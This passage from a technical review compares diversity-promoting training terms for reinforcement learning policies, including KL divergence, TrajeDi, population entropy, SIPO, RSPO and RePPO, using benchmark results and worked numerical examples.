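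- A policy that reverses it scores 0.1 × (−1.12) + 0.9 × 0.77 = +0.58.

Training minimises the loss, so the printed formula favours the copy. A policy that always turns left gets the lowest score, −1.12.

The formula 1/(1 − x) removes the jump for discrete actions, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so x cannot exceed 0. The copy then scores 0.84 and the reversed policy 0.36, which is the right order. Adding a minus sign to the 1 in the printed formula's denominator gives −1/(−1 + x), which equals 1/(1 − x).

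The printed formula may therefore be missing a sign. Other signs in the paper are inconsistent too. Ding and colleagues define the PPO objective J with a minus sign, as something to minimise, but their algorithm then minimises −J. In their formula for PPO with an entropy bonus, return and entropy have opposite signs, so training on it as written would penalise randomness. We can't tell from these inconsistencies what their program computed. The missing sign would hardly matter at log-densities near −48, where the two versions of the diversity loss give 0.021 and 0.020.

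For continuous actions, the alternative, 1/(1 − x), only moves the jump to x = +1. With 40 joints, the average log-density of an exact copy reaches that value at σ = 0.236 instead of 0.248. It would be more reliable to divide each density by the earlier policy's highest density in that state before taking the logarithm. The result never exceeds 0, so 1/(1 − x) stays between 0 and 1, and switching from radians to degrees no longer changes it.

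### Noise lowers the loss too

A policy can also lower the loss by becoming noisier, with or without the repair. For any new policy π and earlier policy π_i,

average of −log π_i(a|s) = entropy of π + KL divergence from π to π_i,

where the average is over actions drawn from π. Making the actions less likely under π_i can therefore mean choosing different actions or choosing more randomly.

In the example with 40 joints and σ = 0.8, moving every mean by 0.8 lowered the average log-density from −48 to −68. Widening the noise from 0.8 to 1.13 without moving the means has the same effect. If one policy starts as an exact copy of another, the loss doesn't push its means on average, because draws on either side of the mean cancel out, but it does push the noise to widen. Separate runs rarely start as exact copies, so the means will usually receive some push. Still, a designer who uses this loss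 should compare the policies' noise levels afterwards, because the ten hands shown to raters might differ mainly in how much they shake.

### The test on three tasks

Ding and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, PPO with an entropy bonus of weight 0.02, and PPO with their diversity loss. They chose three tasks with relatively high success rates: HandOver, Pen and CatchOver2Underarm. For each method and task, they trained ten policies with different seeds for 20,000 episodes and collected ten trajectories from each policy. They measured diversity as the pairwise Euclidean distance between trajectories across the ten policies.

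| Task | Measure | No bonus | Entropy bonus | Diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandOver | Success (%) | 85.4 ± 26.5 | 77.3 ± 23.3 | 85.2 ± 26.3 |
| HandOver | Diversity | 53.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Pen | Success (%) | 74.8 ± 38.9 | 70.4 ± 36.7 | 89.3 ± 27.7 |
| Pen | Diversity | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| CatchOver2Underarm | Success (%) | 76.2 ± 23.5 | 65.4 ± 26.7 | 81.3 ± 24.5 |
| CatchOver2Underarm | Diversity | 53.8 | 54.7 | 57.3 |

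The diversity loss produced the highest diversity on all three tasks. If the methods were equal, a given method would rank first on all three about once in 27 attempts, so this is some evidence that the loss works. But the gains over ordinary PPO were small, at 11% on HandOver, 6.5% on CatchOver2Underarm and 0.6% on Pen.

The diversity figures have no error bars. Each policy trained with the loss avoids the ones before it, so the policies are not independent and each figure describes a single set of ten. One unusual policy would affect 9 of the 45 pairs in its set. Repeating the whole procedure several times would show how much the figure varies between sets.

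The loss did not noticeably reduce success. It led by 14.5 points on Pen, but the standard error of that difference is about 15 points if the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten policies. The entropy bonus had the lowest success rate on every task and made little difference to diversity, even lowering it on Pen. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that randomness can vary behaviour without producing meaningful diversity, and can make learning much less efficient.

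Ding and colleagues introduced the loss because, they write, policies from different seeds are likely to collapse to "very few modes or a single mode" without it. Their results do not show whether this happened. Ordinary PPO scored between 53.0 and 77.9 for diversity, but even ten identical policies would score above zero if objects started in different positions or the actions were noisy. Scoring pairs of trajectories from the same policy would have provided a baseline. If that baseline were about 50 on HandOver, the ordinary runs would have nearly collapsed, and the loss would have almost tripled the difference between policies, from 3.0 to 8.7. If it were 10, the ordinary runs would have been varied even without the loss.

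Failures also complicate the comparison, because a hand that drops an object moves very differently from one that catches it. This increases the measured distance between their trajectories without showing raters another good way to do the task. On Pen, ordinary PPO failed more often than PPO with the diversity loss, so failures may have inflated its diversity score and hidden some of the loss's effect. Measuring distances only between successful trajectories would remove this problem.

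Ding and colleagues also plotted trajectories from four tasks using t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The policies formed well-separated groups, so they were distinguishable, but t-SNE can separate groups that differ only slightly, and it does not preserve the distances between them. According to *Beyond Reward Maximization*, reinforcement learning still has no standard measure of trajectory diversity that works across kinds of task. The most direct test of a set meant for raters would be to show people pairs of successful recordings from each method and ask whether the two hands did the task differently.

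### KL divergence from earlier policies

Other researchers have used the same ingredients, usually for other purposes. Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a single agent and push it away from its own recent past so that it explores more. Their loss is

L_D = L − α × average of D(π, π′),

where L is the usual training loss, π′ is a recent version of the policy, and D is a measure of distance. For A2C, a training method related to PPO, D is the KL divergence from the current policy to each of its five most recent versions. They calculate it in the states that the current policy visits.

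One test used large grids where an agent starts in one corner and earns 1 for reaching the opposite one. In one version, distracting rewards of 0.001 were scattered around the middle. On a 100-by-100 grid with these distractions, DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action, earned 0.010 on average, and DQN with the diversity term earned 0.604. Without the distractions, the agent with the term always reached the far corner, even on a 200-by-200 grid where ordinary DQN never did. On a simulated cheetah, agents with and without the term behaved alike early in training, but the one with the term later learned to balance and run forward quickly.

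These experiments show that pushing a policy away from earlier ones can lead it to a better solution. They do not test whether several finished policies differ from one another. To build a candidate set, a designer could push each new policy away from the finished policies of earlier runs instead of from the agent's own recent versions.

KL divergence has a different problem from Ding and colleagues' loss. For Gaussian policies, it grows with the square of the distance between the means, so the pressure to separate increases as the policies move apart and can overwhelm the task reward. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between policies sometimes became extremely large and made training unstable, so they limited it to a fixed range. They also adjusted α during training, multiplying it by 1.01 when the average distance was at or below a threshold and by 0.99 when it was above, so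 α doubles after about 70 updates in which the policies are too similar.

For A2C, they also weighted each past version by its performance. In one scheme, the worst version repels the current policy with a weight of 1, and the best attracts it with a weight of −1. In another, the weights run from 1 for the worst to 0 for the best. Either scheme would be a poor choice for a candidate set, because a new policy should differ from the best earlier policies as well as the worst.

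Noise can also raise the KL divergence. If a new policy keeps an earlier policy's means but doubles the spread at all 40 joints, the divergence from the new policy to the earlier one is 32. Moving every mean by one standard deviation, with the spread unchanged, gives only 20. Halving the spread while keeping the means gives 13, so this measure also rewards a policy for being less noisy than the earlier one, even when its mean actions are the same.

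Zhou and colleagues' method switches between the task reward and a diversity reward instead of adding them together for every trajectory. It trains on the task reward when a trajectory is sufficiently unlikely under the earlier policies, and on the diversity reward otherwise. A robot that passes on the left would then not learn to do so faster, but once it found a route on the right, it could concentrate on the task. The designer still has to choose how unlikely a trajectory must be to earn the task reward.

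### Divergence over whole trajectories

In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) trained a group of policies together and measured how distinguishable their trajectories were. They wanted an agent that could cooperate with partners it had never met, and expected it to learn this better from a varied group of training partners.

Their term, TrajeDi, builds on the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each policy's probabilities with the group's average. It is 0 when all the policies are the same and can't exceed log n for n policies, so a policy cannot keep collecting reward by moving ever further away. For a trajectory τ of T steps, TrajeDi is

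JSD_γ = (1/n) Σ_i E_i[ (1/T) Σ_t log( δ_i,t(τ) / δ_t(τ) ) ],

where E_i averages over trajectories from policy i, and δ_t is the average of δ_i,t over all n policies. The quantity δ_i,t multiplies together policy i's probabilities for the actions in the trajectory, raising the probability at step t′ to the power γ^|t − t′|. With γ = 0, only the action at step t counts. With γ = 1, every action counts equally, and the term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole trajectories.

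If two deterministic policies choose the same action in every state but one, and their 100-step trajectories each pass through that state once, γ = 1 gives a score of log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for two policies. With γ = 0, the score is a hundredth of that. Lupu and colleagues recommend a lower γ for tasks with many near-identical solutions, where policies could otherwise reach the maximum score by differing in a single trivial action.

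Setting γ = 0 also gives a hundredth of the maximum to two robots that differ only in which way they turn in front of the pillar, even though they take different routes. No value of γ can distinguish a trivial difference in one action from a decisive one, because the formula contains only action probabilities.

Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi on a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Eight of the solutions worth 1 require the players to agree on a matching row and column, but the first column gives 1 with either of the first two rows. A player who picks the first column can therefore cooperate with a partner who prefers either of those rows, without knowing which.

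The researchers trained 50 groups of two policies with TrajeDi, each with a third agent that learned to play with both. They also trained 50 groups without TrajeDi and 50 separate agents. All of them scored perfectly with the partners they had trained with. When paired with partners from other runs, the agents from the TrajeDi groups still scored perfectly, while the others did only slightly better than chance. Training in a group without a diversity term was no better than training alone, which suggests that the two policies in those groups often settled on the same solution.

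The benefit was smaller in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the highest score is 25. *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with partners from other runs, agents averaged 23.65 if they had trained separately, 23.66 if they had trained with an ordinary group, and 24.09 if they had trained with a TrajeDi group.

### Entropy of the average policy

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, object to both of these approaches. KL divergence is unbounded, so using it as a reward may stop training from converging. TrajeDi reweights whole trajectories by their probabilities, which can give its gradient estimates unbounded variance.

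Their own term averages the action probabilities of all n policies and rewards the entropy of the result:

population entropy = entropy of π̄, where π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a|s).

The method adds −α log π̄(a|s) to the reward at every step, so an agent receives more reward for an action that the group as a whole rarely takes. The computation needed to calculate π̄ grows linearly with the number of policies, while comparing every pair grows quadratically.

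Zhao and colleagues derive this from a broader measure, the average entropy of the policies plus the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs, including each policy with itself. Each KL divergence is the average of −log π_j(a|s) over the actions of policy i, minus the entropy of policy i. The entropies cancel in the sum, leaving the average of −log π_j(a|s) over all the pairs. This is the quantity inside Ding and colleagues' loss, without the reciprocal. The average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average, so the broader measure is always at least as large as the population entropy. Raising the population entropy therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the broader measure.

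The measures treat randomness differently. The table shows two policies that each choose between left and right once.

| Two policies | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Population entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One goes left 90% of the time, the other right 90% | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| One goes left 99.9% of the time, the other right 99.9% | 6.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

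Population entropy is the same for two robots that prefer opposite sides as for two that choose at random. KL divergence distinguishes these cases but keeps rising as the policies become more certain, even when a viewer would see hardly any change in their behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare onion soup. They trained groups of five agents in five kitchens. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, raising α from 0 to 0.04 raised the population entropy from 0.988 to 1.791. The maximum for the game's six actions is log 6, or 1.792, so on average the group chose all six almost equally often. Five agents that each committed to a different action could reach only log 5, or 1.609. At least part of the increase must therefore have come from agents acting randomly.

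Their videos show something similar. Without the term, all five pairs of agents followed much the same routine of passing onions, passing a plate and serving the soup. With it, the routines varied more, but one agent threw an onion to a random spot and another behaved in what the researchers call "a highly unexpected way". Training with partners like these may help an agent cope with unfamiliar ones, but raters comparing ways of making soup would probably learn more from two competent cooks with different routines.

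The researchers then trained a final agent with each group and gave it extra practice with the partners it found hardest. It scored higher than agents from several other methods, including TrajeDi, in all five kitchens when paired with a model of human play, and it had the highest average score with real people. One competing method, which varied its partners by using different seeds and saved versions from different stages of training, did worse even with groups of ten. Both the diversity term and the extra practice helped. But the scores measure how well the final agent cooperates, so they are only indirect evidence that the group contained distinct modes.

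### Earlier policies in unfamiliar states

All these terms can require a policy's action probabilities in states it has never visited. Suppose a trip takes 100 steps and, at step 20, a new robot turns right to pass the pillar. For the remaining 80 steps, the loss compares its steering with the output of policies that pass the pillar on the left. Those policies have never driven where the new robot is, so their output there can be arbitrary.

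A robot that drives straight ahead on the right-hand side has found the new route the designer wanted, but it will incur a penalty if an earlier network happens to output "straight ahead" there. If the network outputs "hard left", the robot will get credit for being different at every step. The probabilities may not show that the network is extrapolating. In many PPO programs, σ is a learned number that does not depend on the state, so a policy's action distribution is just as narrow in unfamiliar places as in familiar ones.

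This problem affects TrajeDi less when γ = 1. The right turn makes the whole trajectory very unlikely under a left-hand policy, so that policy's output in later states has little effect on the score. With γ = 0, every later step counts as much as the turn.

A designer can also make the comparison in states that the earlier policies visited. Hong and colleagues do this in their version for DQN, which stores the earlier outputs along with the states where the agent produced them. With finished policies, however, a new robot could be rewarded for steering differently at places on the left-hand route that it no longer reaches. Fu and colleagues also warn that, even in states that both policies visit, rewarding differences in actions can produce behaviour that looks the same.

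## Diversity terms on states, trajectories and chosen features

A penalty on action probabilities may reward a quick turn of the wheels more than a new route around the pillar. Some researchers therefore base the diversity term on what the actions lead to: the states a policy visits, its whole trajectory, or a few features that a designer picks.

### Distance between states

Checking only whether two policies visit different states doesn't show how different the policies are. Fu and colleagues show this on their five-by-five grid. One path runs along the upper edge, another stays close to that edge, and a third keeps well away from it. Neither of the other two shares a cell with the edge path except at the start and finish, so a measure of overlap rates both as equally different from it. The same problem arises in the pillar example. A robot that passes 60 centimetres to the left of the pillar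 shares no exact positions with one that passes 50 centimetres to the left, or with one that passes on the right.

Their solution is to measure how far apart the states are:

D(π_i, π_j) = E[ g(d(s, s′)) ].

Here s is a state that policy i visits, s′ is one that policy j visits, d is the distance between them, and g rescales that distance. On the grid, the Wasserstein distance is 5.7 between the two near-diagonal paths and 11.3 between a near-diagonal path and the edge path. Unlike the action measures, the Wasserstein distance ranks the pairs as a viewer would.

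Their training method, SIPO, produces one policy at a time:

1. Train a policy on the task reward alone and store the states it visits.
2. Train the next policy on the task reward plus a diversity reward for each stored policy j. This reward is larger in states far from those of policy j, and its weight is λ_j.
3. Raise λ_j while the distance to policy j is below a threshold δ, and lower it while the distance is above δ, keeping it between 0 and 10.
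4. Store the new policy's states and return to step 2.

Fu and colleagues set δ by training two policies without a diversity reward and multiplying the distance between them by 1.2 or 1.4. A new policy therefore has to differ from each earlier one by somewhat more than two ordinary runs differ from each other.

SIPO comes in two versions. The kernel version penalises the new policy in each state by the average of exp(−d²/2σ²) over policy j's states. With σ² = 0.02, the value Fu and colleagues used, this term is 0.78 for a stored state at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at 0.2 and only 0.002 at 0.5. A policy that is far away therefore gains almost nothing by moving further. The Wasserstein version trains a network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to policy j's, then rewards the new policy for the gap. The score can only change gradually with distance, so the gap keeps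 growing as the policies move apart.

### Passing routes in simulated football

Fu and colleagues tested SIPO on three situations in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. In one, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The others are a counterattack and a corner kick, in which the policy controls all eleven players on its team. For each method, they trained three sets of four policies and counted the distinct passing routes (the order in which players have the ball) in each set.

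| Method | Three attackers: routes (wins) | Counterattack: routes (wins) | Corner: routes (wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, four seeds | 2.7 (92%) | 1.7 (50%) | 2.0 (71%) |
| SIPO, kernel | 3.0 (93%) | 3.3 (70%) | 2.7 (72%) |
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 3.0 (82%) | 3.0 (41%) | 3.0 (56%) |
| Zhou and colleagues' reward switching | 2.0 (94%) | 2.0 (76%) | 1.6 (23%) |

With three attackers, changing the seed worked almost as well as SIPO. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training is a strong baseline when the set is small. SIPO helped most in the counterattack, where its kernel version found about twice as many routes as ordinary PPO and won more often. The counts vary by 0.5 to 0.8 between repetitions in many cells, so gaps of 0.3 are weak evidence of a real difference.

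Another test supports their warning that idle players can inflate action-based diversity scores. When they added every player's actions to the states that the kernel version compares, the number of routes stayed at 3.0 with three attackers, but fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in the counterattack and from 2.7 to 1.0 at the corner, where the policy controls eleven players.

State-based measures can also fail to match the differences viewers notice. Fu and colleagues first scored football policies by how widely their states spread. In the counterattack, four ordinary policies that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, while four SIPO policies that each used a different route scored 0.0378. The ordinary policies probably scored higher because they shot from more varied positions. The researchers switched to counting routes after they saw that the scores did not match the videos.

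They also warn that a state may include many features unrelated to visible behaviour. Adding random numbers to the states did not reduce the number of routes that the Wasserstein version found. But random numbers have the same distribution under every policy, so no policy can raise its diversity reward by changing them. A harder test would add a feature that the policy controls but viewers ignore, such as the direction an idle player faces.

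### Comparing sets of trajectories

Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, wanted to give an expert several good policies to choose from. Their example is a doctor who could prescribe several small doses of a drug or one large dose, and who knows whether the patient is likely to remember the small ones. They compare policies by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, between their trajectories:

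1. Record trips from the new policy and from each earlier one.
2. Turn each trip into a list of numbers by stacking its states, its actions or both.
3. Choose a similarity function k that is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
4. For each earlier policy, calculate MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)], where x and x′ are trips by the new policy and y and y′ are trips by the earlier one.
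5. Add α times the smallest of these values to the PPO objective, so that the new policy moves away from whichever earlier policy it most resembles.

Suppose one number describes each trip: the robot's sideways position relative to the pillar's centre, in metres. For two trips whose positions differ by d, k is exp(−d²/2). One robot passes on average 1 metre to the left and another 1 metre to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their MMD² is 1.70, out of a possible 2. A third robot also averages 1 metre to the left, but with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its MMD² from the first robot is 0.02. Noise therefore increases the diversity reward much less here than under a penalty on action log-probabilities.

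The result depends on how quickly k falls with distance. If two trips by the same robot differ by 0.3 at each of 100 steps, their squared distance is 9 and their similarity is 0.011, so they count as almost unrelated. Masood and Doshi-Velez used the same width for k in every task. For long trips, a designer would do better to widen k or compare a short summary of each trip.

In one of their tests, which closely resembles the pillar example, an agent has to get around a pit by one of two equally good routes. Ten ordinary PPO runs found only one of the routes, and many failed to reach the goal. Together, the policies trained with the MMD term found both routes. In another test, with goals in four directions, four policies trained with the term covered all four directions.

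Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a similar four-goal task. It found all the goals in four out of five attempts when the goals stayed in place, but did no better than ordinary restarts when their positions changed from trip to trip. They suggest that state-based measures work less well when states vary a lot. If the goal moves, two trips by one policy may look as different as trips by two policies.

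Masood and Doshi-Velez also applied the idea to records of 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Every half-hour, a policy chose one of 36 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers could not try new policies on patients, so they compared the probabilities that each policy assigned to the treatments doctors had given. In effect, this version goes back to comparing action probabilities, because every policy faces the same recorded states. The formula as printed rewards similarity to earlier policies instead of penalising it.

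They learned four policies with an estimated value of about 9.33 each, compared with 9.29 for the doctors' own decisions. For one patient, one policy almost always chose a low drug dose with a medium amount of fluid, while two others also sometimes chose medium and high drug doses. The researchers propose showing such policies to doctors but report no test of which ones doctors would choose.

### Switching between task reward and diversity reward

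If training always adds a diversity reward, a robot that has found a new route may keep swerving wider than it needs to. Zhou and colleagues' switching method, RSPO, avoids this with the following steps:

1. For each earlier policy j, add up −log π_j(a|s) over the trajectory. A high total means that policy j would be unlikely to act this way.
2. If the total reaches a threshold δ_j for every earlier policy, train on the task reward.
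3. Otherwise, ignore the task reward. For each earlier policy whose threshold the trajectory misses, reward every action by −log π_j(a|s).

Zhou and colleagues set each threshold as a multiple of the total that a completely random policy would get, which saves tuning a separate number for every earlier policy.

RSPO measures novelty by action probabilities, so a robot could pass the thresholds by flicking its wheels. Zhou and colleagues recognise this risk and add another diversity reward for harder tasks. They train a network to predict the task rewards that an earlier policy receives, then reward the new policy wherever the prediction is wrong. This encourages the new policy to find new sources of reward as well as new ways to move.

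In Monster-Hunt, where ordinary PPO found only apple-eating, RSPO found four kinds of strategy in 20 rounds: eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner, waiting at an edge, and chasing it together. Without the prediction reward, it never found the chase, which is the best strategy. Without any diversity reward, it found only one kind, because few trajectories passed the thresholds, leaving little data to train on.

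RSPO did less well in Fu and colleagues' football experiments, where it found fewer routes than ordinary seeds in two of the three situations and its policies won only 23% of the time at the corner. The switching rule was a problem as well as the action probabilities. When combined with SIPO's state distances, it found only 1.0 to 1.3 routes, compared with 3.0 when training kept adjusting the weight λ_j.

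A fixed weight on the diversity reward did badly in both studies. Zhou and colleagues found fewer strategies with a fixed weight than with switching. In football, SIPO with a fixed weight found a single route in the situation with three attackers and failed to converge in the other two situations. The studies disagree about switching, but both suggest that the pressure to be different should change during training.

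### Policies that repel one another

In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) train all the policies at once and push them apart from one another. The designer first chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of measured features. For simulated walkers, the descriptor is the fraction of time each foot touches the ground.

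Let f_n be the return of policy n and b_n its descriptor. The method, RePPO, starts from the objective

S = Σ_n f_n − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i f_j) exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖² / ℓ²).

The first sum rewards good policies, and the second penalises pairs of good policies that behave alike. The number ℓ sets how close two descriptors must be before the penalty matters. For two policies with a return of 1 each, S is 2 if they are far apart and 1 if they are identical, so adding a copy of a policy does not increase S.

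Training needs a reward for each time step, and Hedayatian and colleagues derive one from this objective. Let m be the features at one step, for example +1 when a foot touches the ground and −1 when it does not. The gradient of S for policy k is the same as the gradient of ordinary training on the reward

W_k r + c_k · m,

where r is the task reward and

c_k = Σ_{i≠k} (2√(f_k f_i) / ℓ²) exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖² / ℓ²) (b_k − b_i).

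If another policy with a similar gait keeps its front foot on the ground for slightly less time, policy k earns a little reward whenever its own front foot touches the ground. Over many steps, this makes the two gaits more different. The derivation works only for descriptors that add up over a trajectory, such as contact time.

For two policies with a return of 1 and descriptors a distance x apart, the strength of the push is (2x/ℓ²) exp(−x²/ℓ²). With ℓ² = 0.1, the value for three of the four walking tasks, the strength is 0.2 at x = 0.01, peaks at 2.7 near x = 0.22, and drops to about 0.001 at x = 1. At x = 0 there is no push, because b_k − b_i is zero and gives no direction, so exact copies would stay together. But separate networks with different random exploration are unlikely to have exactly the same descriptor, and any small gap gives the push a direction.

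The weight on the task reward causes a more serious problem. The objective sets it to

W_k = 1 − ½ Σ_{i≠k} √(f_i / f_k) exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖² / ℓ²).

W_k is 0.5 with two identical policies, 0 with three, −0.5 with four, and would be −14.5 with 32. A negative weight rewards a policy for doing worse, because lowering the return of a redundant policy also lowers the penalty for overlap. Hedayatian and colleagues tried the exact weight on a simulated humanoid, and training collapsed in all three repetitions. The best policy had an average return of 282, compared with 8,336 when they fixed the weight at 1. Policies that had learned low-scoring behaviour, such as falling over at once, did not recover.

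They therefore fix the task weight at 1 and keep only the push from the original objective. They also put the task and diversity signals on the same scale, limit the total strength of the push, and apply it only between a policy and its nearest neighbours.

### How varied ordinary PPO runs were

Hedayatian and colleagues compared RePPO with the same program without the push, which amounts to training ordinary PPO with different seeds. These runs are the most direct test of seed-level mode collapse among the studies here. They trained sets of 32 policies on four walking tasks and sets of eight on four Atari games, and repeated everything five times. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct behaviours. Both measures in the table exclude policies that largely failed at the task.

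| Task | Vendi score: PPO | Vendi score: RePPO | Mean return: PPO | Mean return: RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 1.82 | 3,683 | 3,011 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.04 | 6.02 | 9,125 | 4,419 |
| Humanoid | 1.28 | 6.38 | 6,744 | 6,130 |
| Walker2D | 1.15 | 4.59 | 6,191 | 4,035 |
| Boxing | 1.72 | 2.96 | 93 | 91 |
| Asterix | 2.46 | 4.01 | 2,945 | 2,939 |
| Seaquest | 1.50 | 4.33 | 1,469 | 1,855 |
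| Ms. Pac-Man | 2.30 | 3.38 | 2,215 | 2,088 |

On the walking tasks, ordinary PPO collapsed almost completely by this measure. If one policy in a set of 32 had entirely different foot contact from the others, the score would be about 1.15. PPO scored 1.04 on HalfCheetah, with almost no variation between the five sets, so probably none of the 160 policies was such an exception. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that cheetahs trained with ordinary PPO were nearly identical.

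The descriptor may miss differences that a viewer would notice. For example, a robot that walks with alternate feet and one that hops on both feet would have identical descriptors if each kept every foot on the ground half the time. The scores are therefore strong evidence of collapse in foot contact, but weaker evidence that all 32 videos looked the same.

The Atari runs varied more. In Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary policies already differed horizontally, the direction in which the games are symmetrical. RePPO also spread its policies vertically, where ordinary runs varied less.

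In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, every ordinary PPO policy patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of the five sets the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every ordinary one. The best policy in each set averaged 3,382 points with RePPO and 1,907 without it. As in the stag hunt, separate runs of ordinary PPO converged on a worse solution.

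The researchers also trained sets of five language-model *adapters* to solve mathematics problems. Each adapter is a small group of extra weights added to one shared model. The descriptor measured how much each solution used program code, explicit checking, mathematical notation, and formatting such as lists. Incorrect solutions counted as neutral, so an adapter could not become more distinctive by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

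| Base model | Measure | PPO | RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Vendi score | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Classifier identifies the adapter | 41% | 82% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Vendi score | 1.03 | 2.57 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Accuracy | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Classifier identifies the adapter | 53% | 81% |

RePPO made the adapters' styles much more distinct but lowered accuracy by about one point. Even with the ordinary adapters, the classifier did better than the 20% expected from guessing, so their wording had some recognisable differences. Their Vendi scores were near 1 because they hardly differed in the four measured features, though their texts were not identical.

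### Keeping the policies competent

RePPO halved the average return on HalfCheetah, although the best policy in each set scored only about 6% below the best ordinary one. Slower gaits may be useful to raters, who might prefer a steady walk to a fast scramble. But if half the candidates can barely move, raters will mostly choose between success and failure.

One way to control this is to adjust the weight of the diversity term. On the humanoid, Hedayatian and colleagues varied the limit on the push. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi score from 3.92 to 6.33 without lowering the average return. Raising it from 1 to 8 added only 0.37 to the Vendi score and cut the average return from 6,200 to 4,691. The designer has to find by trial where a larger weight starts to lower the return, and no weight guarantees that every policy will be good enough.

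Other methods set a minimum return. Fu and colleagues describe two, SMERL and DOMiNO, and wrote their own versions of both. SMERL trains one network that receives a code telling it which behaviour to produce, and rewards it for visiting states that reveal the code. Fu and colleagues set SMERL's return threshold for diversity at 90% of a reference value in each football situation. DOMiNO requires every policy to be nearly optimal while visiting different states.

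SMERL and DOMiNO produced little variety in tests run by the researchers who developed SIPO, a rival method. On a simulated humanoid, the average difference in joint forces between policies was 0.01 for both, compared with 0.71 for the Wasserstein version of SIPO. In football, SMERL found only 1.0 to 1.3 routes, fewer than ordinary training with different random seeds. SMERL did keep a higher return on the humanoid than SIPO, 4,253 against 3,763, while ordinary PPO reached 5,299. SMERL and DOMiNO might do better in their creators' own versions, since these tests were run by developers of a competing method.

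A floor can also make training more stable. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, point out that two policies may head for the same solution while the diversity term drives them apart, so that neither settles. If any return above the floor counts as good enough, both have room to move to different places near that solution. Their method combines the floor with a minimum level of diversity:

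| | Return below the floor | Return above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Policies too similar | Diversity reward only | Diversity reward only, at double weight |
| Policies different enough | Task reward only | Task reward and diversity reward |

Zhou and colleagues object that a floor can rule out whole strategies in multiplayer games, where stable solutions can have very different payoffs. In the stag hunt, a floor at 90% of the best payoff would exclude hunting hares. For a candidate set, the designer could apply the floor only to success, not to speed or style. The wheeled robot would have to reach the charging point, but it could take a slow, wide route.

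Designers can also train policies first and discard the failures afterwards. Hedayatian and colleagues kept policies that reached at least 10% of the best return. They raised the threshold to 25% for Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward just for not falling over. Many Ant policies from competing methods stood almost still and held different legs off the ground, which gave them varied descriptors. The 10% threshold is lenient for raters, since a cheetah running at a tenth of the top speed would pass. Filtering also wastes training runs. On Ant, only 18 of 32 ordinary policies and 12 of 32 RePPO policies passed.

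### Training in sequence or together

SIPO, RSPO and the MMD method train policies one after another, while RePPO and DGPO train them together. Fu and colleagues argue for training in sequence. With ten policies, a method that trains them together and requires every pair to differ must satisfy 45 conditions at once. When policies are trained in sequence, each new one only has to differ from those before it, so the last run has nine conditions.

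When policies are trained in sequence, an early one might block better ones. If the first run settles between two good solutions, both may be too close to it to be allowed. Fu and colleagues prove that halving the required distance is enough to prevent any loss of total return. Suppose training the policies together with a required distance of δ gave a higher total return than training them in sequence with δ/2. Then for some number N, the N best policies from the joint set would all beat the Nth policy in the sequence. The Nth run would have chosen one of them unless each was within δ/2 of one of the N − 1 earlier policies. With N policies and only N − 1 earlier ones, two of the N must be within δ/2 of the same earlier policy. Those two are less than δ apart, which breaks the joint set's distance requirement.

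The proof assumes that every run finds the best policy available to it, which real training rarely does. It also assumes the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The KL divergence does not satisfy this inequality, so the guarantee does not cover methods that use it.

In a navigation task with four landmarks, training policies one after another found 3.5 landmarks on average, while training them together found 2.0. With five landmarks, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2. In the eleven-player football situations, training four policies together needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' graphics card.

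But training in sequence takes longer. Chen and colleagues train all their strategies in one shared network. On two tasks where both their method and RSPO found every solution, theirs converged 1.7 times as fast on the easier task and more than 15 times as fast on the harder one. RePPO trains 32 separate policies at the same time by pushing similar policies apart instead of enforcing a minimum distance between every pair.

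With a fixed total amount of training on the humanoid, increasing the number of policies from 8 to 64 raised RePPO's Vendi score from 3.76 to 6.97. The average return was about 6,200 with 16 or 32 policies but fell to 5,522 with 64, because each policy got less training. A designer who trains policies one at a time can stop when new runs no longer add a useful behaviour, instead of having to choose the number in advance.

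### Who chooses the features

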